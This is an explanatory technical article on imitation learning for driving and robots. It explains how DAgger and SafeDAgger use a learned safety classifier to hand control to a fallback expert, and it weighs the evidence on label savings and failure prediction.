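# Safety policies that switch between a learned policy and a fallback policy during imitation learning

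## Imitation learning and the cost of asking an expert

Imitation learning trains a machine to perform a task by copying an expert, who may be a person or another program. As the expert performs the task, a recorder stores the machine's sensor readings and the expert's responses to them. A learning algorithm then uses these demonstrations to fit a function that maps sensor readings to actions. Engineers use this approach for robots, drones and cars because tasks such as driving down a road are easy to demonstrate but very hard to write out as rules.

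When a car learns to steer, the *state* is the full situation at one moment: the car's position and speed, the shape of the road, and the other traffic. The car receives only part of this information as an *observation*, such as one frame from a camera behind the windshield. A *policy* is a function from observations to actions, here from a camera frame to a steering angle, and the car applies it many times a second. In ALVINN, a 1989 system from Carnegie Mellon University, the observation was an image of 30 by 32 pixels and the policy was a neural network with 30 outputs, which ranged from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (about 1991) that the network could steer a van by itself after about five minutes of watching a person drive.

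Plain supervised learning on such recordings is called *behaviour cloning*. For each recorded frame, the algorithm compares the policy's steering angle with the expert's and adjusts the policy to shrink the average difference. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip company NVIDIA collected about 72 hours of human driving and trained a much larger network this way. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

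### How small errors compound

Both systems supplemented the raw recordings. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no frames from a car drifting towards the verge, and no steering commands that bring such a car back. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted each image sideways, seven times in each direction in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the steering angle to match. Bojarski and colleagues warned that a network trained only on the human driver's data would let the car slowly drift off the road, so they added frames from side cameras and paired each with a command that would return the car to its proper position in two seconds. Both fixes work because simple geometry gives the right correction for a car half a metre off centre, but few other tasks allow corrections to be calculated so easily.

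In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) trained a small drone to avoid trees by imitating a human pilot. Pilots swerve early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller was less accurate and flew the drone head-on towards trunks, closer than the pilot had ever been. It then needed to turn hard, but the recordings contained no examples of such a turn.

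Statisticians call this kind of mismatch *covariate shift*. The inputs a model receives in use follow a different distribution from its training inputs. In imitation learning, the policy itself causes the shift because each action affects the next observation. A slight steering error moves the car off centre, where the policy has less training data and makes more errors, which move the car further off centre.

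*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on how much a learned policy's errors add to its total cost. If an episode lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε on states that *the expert* visits, then the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound is tight, so on some problems the excess cost grows with the square of the episode's length.

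A small example shows why the bound grows with the square of the episode length. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the policy errs on one step in a thousand, and the car never gets back on the road after its first error, incurring the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step. The chance of an error during the episode is about one in ten. The first error falls, on average, about halfway through, so the expected loss is about 0.1 × 50 = 5, within the bound of 100² × 0.001 = 10. In a 200-step episode, an error is about twice as likely and leaves about twice as many steps on which to incur loss, so the expected loss roughly quadruples, and the bound rises to 40.

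A second bound covers a policy that errs with probability ε on the states it visits itself. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. The extra cost over an episode of T steps is then at most uTε, which grows linearly with T. With u = 3 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.3 for 100 steps and 0.6 for 200. Using the same ε for both policies slightly favors the second, because a low error rate is harder to reach on the wider range of states that a fallible driver gets into. The second policy's advantage disappears when even the expert cannot repair a mistake, because u can then be as large as T.

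### DAgger

The states a policy will visit can't be known until the policy exists, and they change with every round of training. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation; Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) deals with this by alternating between driving and training. From here on, the policy in training is the *learner*.

1. The expert drives. The algorithm stores each observation with the expert's action and trains a first learner on these pairs.
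2. The learner drives, alone or with the expert taking some of the steps, and its mistakes carry the car into new states.
3. For every state on that drive, the expert supplies the action that it would have taken. The request is a *query* and the answer is a *label*.
4. The algorithm adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new learner on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the designer keeps the learner that does best on validation data.

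At each time step, the car executes the expert's action with probability β, the mixing weight, and the learner's action otherwise. The algorithm stores the expert's action as the label either way. β usually starts at 1, because there is no useful learner yet, and must shrink towards 0 for the guarantee to hold. A designer can halve it every round or drop it to 0 straight after the first. Ross and colleagues tried both schedules on the video game Super Mario Bros., where halving did slightly better (an average distance of 3,030 per stage against 2,980). They suspected that when β dropped straight to 0, the early learners, acting without the expert, had filled the dataset with scenes of Mario stuck against the same obstacle. When β shrank by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower.

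DAgger's clearest result came from the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space and has no barriers. Behaviour cloning did not improve as the human expert recorded more laps, because good laps look much alike. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled frames per round, and after 15 rounds its learner never fell off the track.

Theorists have since qualified the contrast between square and linear growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that DAgger cannot improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that behaviour cloning can achieve linear growth if it trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner for assigning low probability to the expert's action. Their result assumes that the expert is deterministic, that the learner can represent it exactly,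 and that the learner uses the same parameters at every time step. Under those conditions, interactive methods have no general advantage when expert data is counted in whole recorded episodes.

Behaviour cloning can do worse when actions are continuous, as in steering. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct control problems in which any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from expert recordings has an error that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. This happens even in stable systems, where disturbances die away by themselves. More elaborate policies can avoid the exponential growth, for instance by committing to several actions at a time ("action chunking"), and so can plain cloning if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield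 Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that in unstable systems, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid the exponential growth.

The unit of cost also matters. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts labelled states instead of episodes and analyses a version of DAgger that asks for one label per episode. This version has a better guarantee than behaviour cloning whenever an interactive label costs well under R/μ times as much as a recorded one, where R is the largest total reward in an episode and μ is the most reward that one mistake can lose. An interactive label can therefore cost more when mistakes are easier to recover from. With R = 100 and μ = 5, it could cost several times as much as a recorded label and the method would still have the better guarantee. On several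 simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels.

### What DAgger asks of the expert

DAgger in its original form queries the expert once for every state it collects, as Zhang and Cho (2016) note in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Twenty rounds on the kart track required about 20,000 labels. The Mario experiments used 5,000 per round, or 100,000 in all. A human driver would tire long before labeling that many states. It was practical in Mario only because the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state.

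DAgger also risks physical damage, because it needs data from the states the learner reaches, and a half-trained learner can crash into trees. In the forest flights, the pilot could take control or force an emergency landing, so the dataset lacked the states just before a crash. Ross and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds as long as some learnable policy can stay within the region the pilot allowed.

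People also label badly when their actions have no effect on the vehicle. While the learner flew the drone, the pilot moved a joystick whose commands went only into the dataset. The pilot could easily choose left or right, but struggled to judge how far to turn without seeing the drone respond, and often turned too much. The labels also came late, because the pilot had to react to unexpected swerves. The researchers added a line on the screen to show roughly where each command would take the drone, and let the pilot label the flight afterwards from video at a third of normal speed.

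In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten students teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Policies trained on 60 remote-controlled demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for policies trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 of the learner's own attempts, which the students labelled afterwards from video. Five students then tried to reproduce, in the labelling interface, the commands they had just given by remote control. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for translation. Poor labels may not account for the whole gap in success rates, since the learner's attempts also led to positions that required backing up or turning sharply, which is harder to learn. In a simulated grid world with a flawless expert,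 DAgger beat demonstrations when the learner was a simple linear model and matched them when it was a deep decision tree.

Raising β lets the expert control more steps, but these are mixed in with steps the learned policy controls. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue in *HG-DAgger* that a driver whose commands take effect on only some steps perceives this as steering lag and drives differently in response. In their simulated driving tests, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as β fell, and they suspect that worsening labels were the cause.

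### Who decides when the expert takes over

Their 2018 alternative, HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), lets a human expert decide when to switch. The expert watches the learner drive. When they judge the car to be in danger, they turn the wheel to take control, steer back to safety and press a button to return control. The algorithm stores labels only from these recoveries, so the expert can feel the car respond while providing them and doesn't have to label stretches that the learner handles well. The learner consists of several neural networks, and at each takeover the algorithm also logs how much their outputs disagree. It averages the last quarter of this log to estimate how much disagreement signals danger. Kelly and colleagues suggested that this threshold could one day trigger an automatic switch.

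The HG-DAgger paper compares the method with behaviour cloning and DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. All three methods started from the same 10,000 labels and then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In tests with a real car and simulated obstacles, behaviour cloning had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. The paper cautions that so few drives carry little statistical weight, though its simulations also favoured HG-DAgger. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses HG-DAgger to test whether robots that commit to long runs of actions benefit mainly because their errors compound less.

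Human gating reduces the number of labels the expert must provide, but someone has to watch the car the whole time. Kelly and colleagues rule the method out wherever a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly. *Robot-gated* methods let the system decide when to switch control. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), for example, a program determines at every time step whether the robot or its human supervisor should be in control. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes the purpose as relieving people of continuous monitoring. The program must detect trouble without the expert's answer, because querying the expert at every step to check on the learner would save no queries.

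Such a system has three roles. The *primary policy* is the learner, which acts by default and improves with training. The *reference policy* is a trusted human or program that takes over from the learner, and in most of these methods it is also the expert that the learner imitates. The *safety policy* chooses which of the two acts at each step. Zhang and Cho set out this division in SafeDAgger, where the safety policy is itself learned. Their reference policy was a rule-based controller that read the true state of a driving simulator, while the learner and the safety policy received only the camera image.

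## How a safety policy learns to predict the learner's errors

SafeDAgger's safety policy is a classifier that uses the camera image at each step to estimate whether the learner's steering will be close to the expert's. Zhang and Cho called it a safety policy in 2016 and a "safety classifier", with the same definition, in the 2017 conference version of their paper, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*.

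### The target and the loss

The definition starts from the *action discrepancy*, which measures how far apart the two policies are in a state s:

d(s) = ‖a(s) − a′(s)‖²

Here a(s) is the learner's action, a′(s) is the reference policy's action, and the double bars denote the distance between them. A designer can choose a different measure to suit the task. Zhang and Cho compared only steering angles, so a learner that drove straight at a stationary lorry without braking would have had a discrepancy of zero if the expert also steered straight while stopping.

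The safety policy's training target is 1 ("safe") if the discrepancy d(s) is at most a threshold τ, and 0 ("unsafe") otherwise. Steering angles ran from −1 to 1, and τ was 0.0025, which made roughly a fifth of the first training examples unsafe. Because d is a squared distance, the cut-off is a steering difference of √0.0025 = 0.05, or 2.5% of the full range. If the expert steers at 0.10, a learner that steers at 0.14 has a discrepancy of 0.0016 and a target of 1, while one that steers at 0.16 has a discrepancy of 0.0036 and a target of 0. Some later papers reverse the labels. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses 1 for unsafe, as do the sample images in Zhang and Cho's appendix.

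The safety policy outputs a probability p that the target is 1. Training adjusts it to minimise the *binary cross-entropy* over N stored observations, where yₙ is the target for observation n:

L = −(1/N) Σ [yₙ ln pₙ + (1 − yₙ) ln(1 − pₙ)]

Only one of the two terms contributes to the loss for each observation. If p is 0.9 and the state is safe, the loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11. If the state is unsafe, the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.3, which is more than twenty times as large. For a group of images that the network cannot tell apart, the loss is lowest when p equals the share of them that are safe. On the road, the learner keeps control while p is above one half.

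The safety policy's training targets change whenever the learner changes, so after each round of training, the algorithm compares the new learner's actions with the stored expert actions and retrains the safety policy on the result, without querying the expert again. Zhang and Cho also trained a version to predict the discrepancy one second ahead, about 30 control steps in their simulator, and saw a similar trend.

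### The network

The learner is a convolutional network, which applies small filters across an image in successive layers to turn pixels into more abstract features. It passes a colour image of 160 by 72 pixels through five such layers. The output of the fifth goes to the layers that compute the steering angle and the brake signal, and it is also the safety policy's only information about the road. The safety policy adds two fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, and a final two-way output for safe and unsafe.

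Zhang and Cho also trained the learner to output ten facts about the scene, such as whether there is a lane to the left and how far away the car in front is. The car does not use these outputs when it drives, but training on them improved the learner. The training also forces the fifth layer to carry information about lanes and traffic, which the safety policy can use.

### What "without querying" covers

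Zhang and Cho stress that the safety policy works without querying the reference policy, but this is true only of the decision to take over. The other operations in the table need expert actions.

| Operation | Does it use the expert's action? |
|---|---|
| Recording the first datasets | Yes, for every frame |
| Training the safety policy | Yes, from storage |
| Deciding whether to take over | No |
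| Driving after a takeover | Yes, at every step |
| Deciding when to hand back | Not in SafeDAgger, though it is available |

The last row shows an inefficiency in SafeDAgger. During a takeover, the system has both the expert's action and the learner's proposed action, so it can calculate the actual discrepancy. SafeDAgger still uses the predicted discrepancy, and Hoque and colleagues point out that a wrong prediction can end the takeover too early. LazyDAgger compares the two actions directly.

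When the reference policy is a program, as in Zhang and Cho's simulator, a takeover takes only a little computation. When it is a person, each takeover is a request for the expert to stop other work and drive. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes between algorithms that query labels and robots that request help. A SafeDAgger takeover with a human expert is both a label query and a request for help.

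Querying the expert only in flagged states also skews the safety policy's later training data. If the safety policy wrongly flags a state, the expert takes over, and the expert's action shows that the discrepancy was small. If it wrongly passes a state, the learner stays in control, and there is no expert action to reveal the mistake. New data can therefore correct false alarms directly, but can correct missed alarms only when similar states are flagged. More data may not improve the predictor. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) tested a different failure predictor at several stages of training and found no consistent improvement across environments.

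### Why predicting errors might be easier than driving

Zhang and Cho expect the safety policy to work where the learner fails, partly because it has a separate training set, which they say makes it more robust to unseen states. But the reference policy records both training sets on the same tracks, so both lack the same off-course states.

Zhang and Cho note in a footnote that one could set aside part of the original data for the safety policy. Hoque and colleagues did this in their simulated walking tasks, randomly splitting 4,000 recorded pairs into 2,800 for the learner and 1,200 for the safety policy. A random split adds no kinds of state that the full recording lacked. But it does give a fair measurement of the learner's errors, because the learner has not trained on the safety policy's pairs, and that measurement matters more than robustness.

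Zhang and Cho's other reason, which they consider more important, is that the line between safe and unsafe states is simpler than the mapping from images to steering angles. The safety policy might only have to tell a crowded road from an empty one. They sorted twenty sample frames by the output of the first safety policy, and the policy seemed to rely on the presence of other cars and the entry to a sharp curve. This fits their argument, though twenty frames are weak evidence.

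A simple boundary predicts errors only coarsely. To be sure that the learner's steering is within 0.05 of the expert's, a network would have to estimate the expert's angle about that precisely, and if the shared features made this possible, the learner could use them to steer correctly itself. The safety policy can realistically learn which kinds of scene tend to produce errors. Suppose the learner errs on 60% of frames at the entry to sharp bends and on 5% elsewhere. A classifier that flags every sharp bend raises a false alarm on the other 40% of those frames and misses all the errors elsewhere. That may be acceptable if switching to the fallback unnecessarily does little harm. The predictions get worse as the learner improves, because once it has mastered bends and traffic, its remaining errors may have no obvious cue in common.

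### The safety policy as a value function

In reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from rewards instead of an expert's actions, a *value function* gives the total reward a policy can expect from a given state onwards. In the 2017 version of the SafeDAgger paper, Zhang and Cho interpret the safety policy as a value function. They assume that a run earns a single reward at its end, which is 1 if the learner acted exactly like the reference policy and 0 otherwise.

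The match is looser than they suggest. With that reward, the value is the probability that the learner agrees with the expert at every remaining step, but the safety policy is trained to predict agreement at only one step. Suppose 50 steps remain and the learner agrees with probability 0.98 at each, independently of the others. A perfect safety policy would output 0.98, but the value would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36.

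A policy can also agree closely with the expert and still fail at the task. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared five lines of robot-arm policies by their action error on recordings held out from training. With 200 training episodes each, the lines with lower error tended to do worse on the real arm, and the line with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Within each line, more training data reduced error and increased successes. The comparison between lines is only indirect evidence about SafeDAgger, which compares different states for the same learner, but it suggests that a small discrepancy should not be treated as proof of safety.

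A value function can choose actions if it comes with a model of the world that predicts the state each action would lead to. The program then takes the action that leads to the state with the highest value. SafeDAgger has no such model, so its safety policy cannot drive the car. Zhang and Cho suggest a version that takes a state and an action together and predicts safety at the next step, which would be closer to a *Q function*, which gives the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. Even this version would drive badly, because it would favour any state in which the learner and expert steer alike. For example, a car that stopped on an empty straight road could keep scoring well indefinitely.

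### The shortage of unsafe examples

SafeDAgger's two training steps conflict. The first fits the learner to all the data so that its actions match the expert's on every frame. The second trains the safety policy on frames where the learner's and expert's actions differ, and takes most of those frames from the same data. If the first step succeeds, the second has almost no unsafe examples. A network that outputs "safe" for every image would then score almost perfectly in training but would never flag an error on the road.

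The same problem occurs in image classification. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained a small network on a classifier's features to predict the classifier's mistakes, and noted that the classifier's overfitting left few mistakes to learn from. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) warns that such predictors may fail when the classifier's training accuracy is high.

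The shortage of unsafe examples was not severe at the start of the SafeDAgger experiments. After the first round of supervised learning, 77.70% of the training examples counted as safe and 22.30% as unsafe. Zhang and Cho had chosen the threshold τ to produce about this proportion. A designer can get 20% unsafe examples from any learner by lowering τ far enough, but if the learner fits its data closely, many of those examples will show only harmless differences from the reference policy. If τ stays fixed while the learner improves, unsafe examples can still run out.

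A held-out safety set helps because the learner never trains on it. The table illustrates the size of this benefit with invented numbers. It assumes that the learner's error exceeds τ on 0.2% of the frames it has trained on, and on 10% of held-out frames at first, falling to 3% as the learner improves. The main dataset grows each round, but the safety set stays at 3,000 frames.

| Frames in main dataset | Unsafe frames in it | Unsafe frames in safety set | Unsafe share of all frames |
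|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 300 | 2.5% |
| 40,000 | 80 | 180 | 0.6% |
| 97,000 | 194 | 90 | 0.3% |

At first, the safety set supplies 300 of the 320 unsafe examples. By the last row, the unsafe share is close to the 0.2% that the main dataset would give by itself. Part of this decline is a real improvement, because the learner makes fewer errors on new frames. The rest is dilution, since the unsafe share would have fallen to about 0.5% even if the learner's error rate on held-out frames had stayed at 10%.

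The frames that the learner has memorised also have misleading labels. Suppose the safety set in the last row contains 100 frames of sharp bends, and the learner errs on 60 of them. The learner has also trained on 10,000 frames of similar bends in the main dataset, and it errs on only 20 of those. If the safety policy cannot tell the two groups apart, it sees 80 frames labelled unsafe out of 10,100 and learns to output a probability of about 0.99 that a sharp bend is safe. The true probability on a new bend is 0.4, so the learner should have given up control.

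The held-out set also contains few of the unusual states that the learner reaches on its own. Those states enter the main dataset after takeovers, and the learner then trains on them before the algorithm recalculates their targets. The algorithm could instead store each discrepancy at the takeover, before the learner has trained on that frame. The stored discrepancies would be fair measurements of an earlier version of the learner, not the current one.

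Several remedies are possible, each with a cost:

- **Training on held-out data alone.** This removes the dilution but leaves a small dataset. Corbière and colleagues tried it with 10% of their images, and error prediction got worse in five of six tests. On handwritten digits, one network's score fell from 57% to 33% on a measure where 100% means perfect detection of errors. A small held-out set contains few mistakes when the classifier is accurate. The one slight improvement came on a dataset where the classifier was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of held-out ones.
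- **Enlarging the held-out set.** A designer could send a fixed share of each round's new labels to the safety set. This would also bring in states from the learner's own driving, but the learner would lose those labels as training data.
- **Predicting the size of the error.** A binary target treats a steering difference of 0.06 the same as one of 0.6. Corbière and colleagues found that a graded target beat a right-or-wrong one on two datasets, by about two percentage points, and suggested that the extra detail helps most when errors are scarce.
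- **Giving unsafe examples more weight.** Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, weight failure steps by the ratio of ordinary steps to failure steps. In the last row of the table, each unsafe frame would count about 350 times. The safety policy would then flag the sharp bends, along with every other kind of scene that had an above-average share of unsafe frames, so false alarms would multiply.

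Podolinsky and colleagues also collected failures deliberately. Their dataset has 3,180 annotated runs of robot policies, and they trained their detector on the part of each failed run before the failure, because later frames show only what a run looks like after it has failed. This method supplies dangerous states directly, but someone has to let the robot fail, which SafeDAgger was partly designed to avoid, and then mark when the run went wrong.

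Evidence on how much the shortage matters in practice is mixed. *ThriftyDAgger* tested a version of SafeDAgger that trained its classifier on the growing set of human actions, and the paper describes no separate safety set. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, this version triggered about four takeovers per successful episode after training, more than any other method compared. This suggests that the shortage does not always keep the classifier from triggering takeovers. The high count may be due to the classifier's threshold, which marked about 20% of states as unsafe.

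Hoque and colleagues observed missed alarms on a physical robot that had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth, with ten trials for each method. Under SafeDAgger's switching rule, three trials failed because the classifier did not request help even though the actual discrepancy was large. LazyDAgger, which starts takeovers by the same rule, failed twice, both times for this reason. The classifier also reused the learner's convolutional layers, so these trials cannot show whether a shortage of unsafe examples caused the missed alarms.

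### The cost of sharing the learner's features

Sharing features saves computation, but the safety policy can't use any information that the learner's features leave out. If two images produce the same output from the fifth layer, the safety policy must give both the same score. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls it *feature collapse* when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. For example, a learner trained only in dry weather might have features that respond to lane markings but not to the road surface. A flooded road with visible markings would then produce the same features as a dry one, and the safety policy would classify it as safe.

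*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that this loss is unavoidable under idealised conditions. If a classifier trains on only one kind of image, such as X-rays, and compresses its features as far as the task allows, it discards all information about the kind of image, because that information never helps to separate one class from another. Real networks compress less completely, but the effect is still large. Detectors built on networks trained on medical images had a false positive rate of 53% even when tested on handwritten digits. SafeDAgger's ten extra outputs encourage the learner to keep information about lanes and traffic, but not about weather, lighting or a dirty lens.

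Separate features solve only part of the problem. Yang and colleagues also tested a detector that used a general-purpose image network without further training. Its false positive rate was 0.9% on images of the wrong kind, but 79.7% on unfamiliar images of the right kind, where the differences are subtler. They therefore recommend two stages, in which general features reject images of the wrong kind and the trained classifier's features then judge the rest. In a car, the first stage might catch a blocked camera and the second an unusual junction, though their experiments covered image classification, not driving.

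Features from a large robot policy can help detect its failures. *SAFE* (2025) studies vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. It trains a small classifier on the models' last-layer features, using both successful and failed runs. One version averaged 81 on tasks from its training set and 78 on new tasks, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 means perfectly separating failed runs from successful ones.

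In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same version of SAFE on only the first quarter of each run. With one robot policy, its score fell from 77.3 on familiar tasks to 58.9 on new ones, and with another from 73.7 to 71.0. They attribute the weakness to features that mix the appearance of the scene with the behaviour of the policy. Their own detector instead uses the size of the robot's commands and the consistency of successive plans. With the first policy, it scored 80.1 on familiar tasks and 71.4 on new ones. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines the two approaches by measuring how far the last-layer features lie from the training data and checking whether successive plans agree. It needs no failed runs for training.

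## Collecting training data under a safety policy

During data collection, when SafeDAgger's safety policy marks a frame as unsafe, the fallback policy takes over the steering and the frame becomes a training example. The takeover helps keep the car on the road, and training only on the unsafe frames reduces the number of labels. A designer could also use the safety policy for just one of these purposes.

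### The loop, line by line

The algorithm in Zhang and Cho's paper begins with four steps that run once, and then repeats the other four.

1. The reference policy drives and records the main dataset, with a label for every frame.
2. The reference policy drives again and records a separate safety set.
3. The algorithm trains the first learner on the main dataset.
4. It compares that learner's actions with the stored labels in both datasets and trains the first safety policy on the result.
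5. The car drives with switching. At each frame it executes the learner's action if the safety policy outputs "safe", and the reference policy's action if the output is "unsafe".
6. The algorithm discards every frame marked safe. It adds the unsafe frames, with the reference policy's actions as labels, to the main dataset.
7. It trains the learner on the enlarged dataset.
8. It retrains the safety policy on the enlarged dataset and the safety set, using the new learner's errors.

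After the last round, the algorithm returns both networks, the learner and the safety policy, whereas DAgger returns only a learner. The safety policy can therefore continue to safeguard the learner when it is deployed.

If a drive lasts 1,000 frames and the safety policy flags 80 of them, the reference policy steers for those 80 frames and the learner for the other 920. DAgger would add all 1,000 labelled frames to the dataset, while SafeDAgger adds only the 80 flagged ones. SafeDAgger discards the rest, including any unsafe frames that the safety policy failed to flag.

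### What protection adds and what it costs

Takeovers let a drive continue past the places where the learner fails. Without them, a learner that can't get round the second bend on a track will leave the road there on every drive and never collect data from the third bend. With switching, the reference policy steers through the second bend and then hands back control. Zhang and Cho point out that DAgger could do this only if a person stood ready to take over, as the pilot did in the forest flights.

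A learner that never gets into trouble collects no examples of recovering from it. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) tested a version of SafeDAgger's rule that switches according to the actual difference between the learner's and the expert's actions, instead of a predicted one. The task was to balance a simulated pendulum upright. The expert labelled every frame, regardless of who was in control, so the experiment separates the effect of switching from the effect of selecting which frames to label. The rule rarely let the learner move the pendulum away from the paths the expert would have taken, and Menda and colleagues judged the data hardly more informative than ordinary demonstrations. Their evidence is thin, since it consists of plots of three rounds of training, but the rule's behaviour at extreme thresholds is consistent with their judgement. If the threshold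 τ is zero, the expert is in control almost all the time and the method becomes behaviour cloning. As τ rises, the learner is in control more often and encounters more of its own mistakes, with less protection from them.

*TubeDAgger* (2025) credits SafeDAgger with a better trade-off between safety and exploration than DAgger. That can only be true for some values of τ.

### The TORCS experiment

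Zhang and Cho tested the whole loop in TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator. They changed the road surfaces to show various lane layouts, so that the tracks resembled highways. They collected data on seven tracks and tested on three others. Each training track had 40 other cars, driven by the same rule-based controller as the reference policy, which had access to the simulator's true state. The controller stayed in its lane at up to the speed limit, changed lanes to pass a slower car if another lane was free, and braked if none was.

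Three rounds of data collection followed the initial training. In SafeDAgger's rounds, the car collected 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 flagged frames. In DAgger's rounds, the learner drove alone and the reference policy labelled up to 390,000 frames per round. The researchers then randomly sampled 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 of these, so that both learners had the same amount of new training data.

Each car drove up to three laps of each test track, once on an empty road and once in traffic. A run ended if the car left the track. The researchers counted completed laps, measured the damage per lap from collisions with other cars, and calculated the mean squared difference between the learner's steering and the reference policy's.

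Before any SafeDAgger round, the first learner had trained only on the reference policy's own driving and did not drive well by itself. With the safety policy switched on, it drove perfectly by both the lap and damage measures. The reference policy drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% of the time in traffic. This is good evidence that the learned switch protects the car, but it doesn't show that the switch needed to be learned, because Zhang and Cho did not compare it with a fixed rule that used the reference policy for a similar share of the time, such as "take over at every sharp bend and behind any other car".

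The learner's own driving improved over the three rounds. After the third, it completed all its laps without damage while the safety policy was off. This is a modest standard, since the test was only nine laps in each traffic condition, three on each of three tracks. DAgger's learner improved much more slowly on both measures, and its steering stayed further from the reference policy's. Recording more of the reference policy's driving did not produce a good learner either.

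Zhang and Cho also report "a clear downward trend" in the reference policy's share of the driving from round to round, and a much slower fall for a learner trained with DAgger. Because the safety policy determines this share, it would also fall if the safety policy missed more errors, which is a real risk once unsafe training examples become scarce. This is unlikely to be the main explanation in TORCS, because the learner improved when it drove alone.

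### How much labelling the method saves

Zhang and Cho report that DAgger made up to 39 times as many queries as SafeDAgger, but that ratio holds only for the third round.

| Round | DAgger queries, at most | SafeDAgger queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390,000 | 30,000 | 13 |
| 2 | 390,000 | 30,000 | 13 |
| 3 | 390,000 | 10,000 | 39 |
| Total | 1,170,000 | 70,000 | 17 |

If one frame is recorded at each of the simulator's 30 control steps per second, SafeDAgger's labels would amount to about 39 minutes of driving and DAgger's to almost 11 hours. These totals exclude the initial recordings, which for SafeDAgger include the extra safety set.

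Even the ratio of 17 comes mostly from how the researchers ran DAgger. They queried the reference policy on every frame, then randomly discarded most of the answers. The learner drove alone in these rounds, so the answers did not affect where the car went. The researchers could have drawn 30,000 frames at random from that driving and queried only those. The learner would have had the same kind of training set, and the number of queries would have matched SafeDAgger's in every round.

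SafeDAgger may not reduce the amount of driving needed to collect labels. If the safety policy flags 7.7% of frames, the car has to drive for about 390,000 frames to collect 30,000 labels. As the learner improves, the safety policy flags a smaller share of frames, so the car has to drive longer for each new label.

The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that, for the same number of labels, the learner gained more from flagged frames in protected drives than from random frames in unprotected drives. This result is useful when labels are expensive. But the comparison varies both how the frames were chosen and whether the drives were protected. Separating the two effects would take two more tests, one with random frames from protected drives and one with flagged frames from unprotected drives.

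Zhang and Cho also do not report repeating training with different random seeds, the starting values that determine a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Their expert was a program rather than a person, and later experiments with people only partly fill this gap. In Kelly and colleagues' experiments, the human drivers who supplied labels themselves decided when to take over. Hoque and colleagues used SafeDAgger's switching rule with a human supervisor in the cloth-folding trials, but did not retrain the robot on the supervisor's actions.

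Hoque and colleagues ran the full loop on three simulated tasks in which a robot learns to walk or run, with three seeds per task and a trained program as the expert. SafeDAgger used roughly a tenth as many expert actions as DAgger. On the four-legged "ant" task, however, it used so little expert help that its learner did worse than those trained by every other method compared, including behaviour cloning with some extra recordings. They suspect that the interventions ended too early.

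### Is selection better than chance?

*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) directly compared two ways of choosing expert queries in a simple car-racing game. Both versions let the learner drive alone and then queried the expert on a fixed share of the frames, chosen either at random or by how much several variants of the learner disagreed. Each setting had five seeds and ten rounds.

When Haridas and colleagues labelled 40% of frames, every run produced a learner that could complete a lap. They suggest that neighbouring frames look so alike that skipping some hardly matters. At 20%, selection succeeded in all five runs with each of two settings for measuring disagreement, while random choice succeeded in two of five. If selection made no difference, all three failures would fall in the random group only about 2% of the time. The results at 10% are unclear because random choice has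 two successes in five runs in the paper's table but none in its text. Selection therefore helped most clearly at 20%, and it did so without any protection from crashes.

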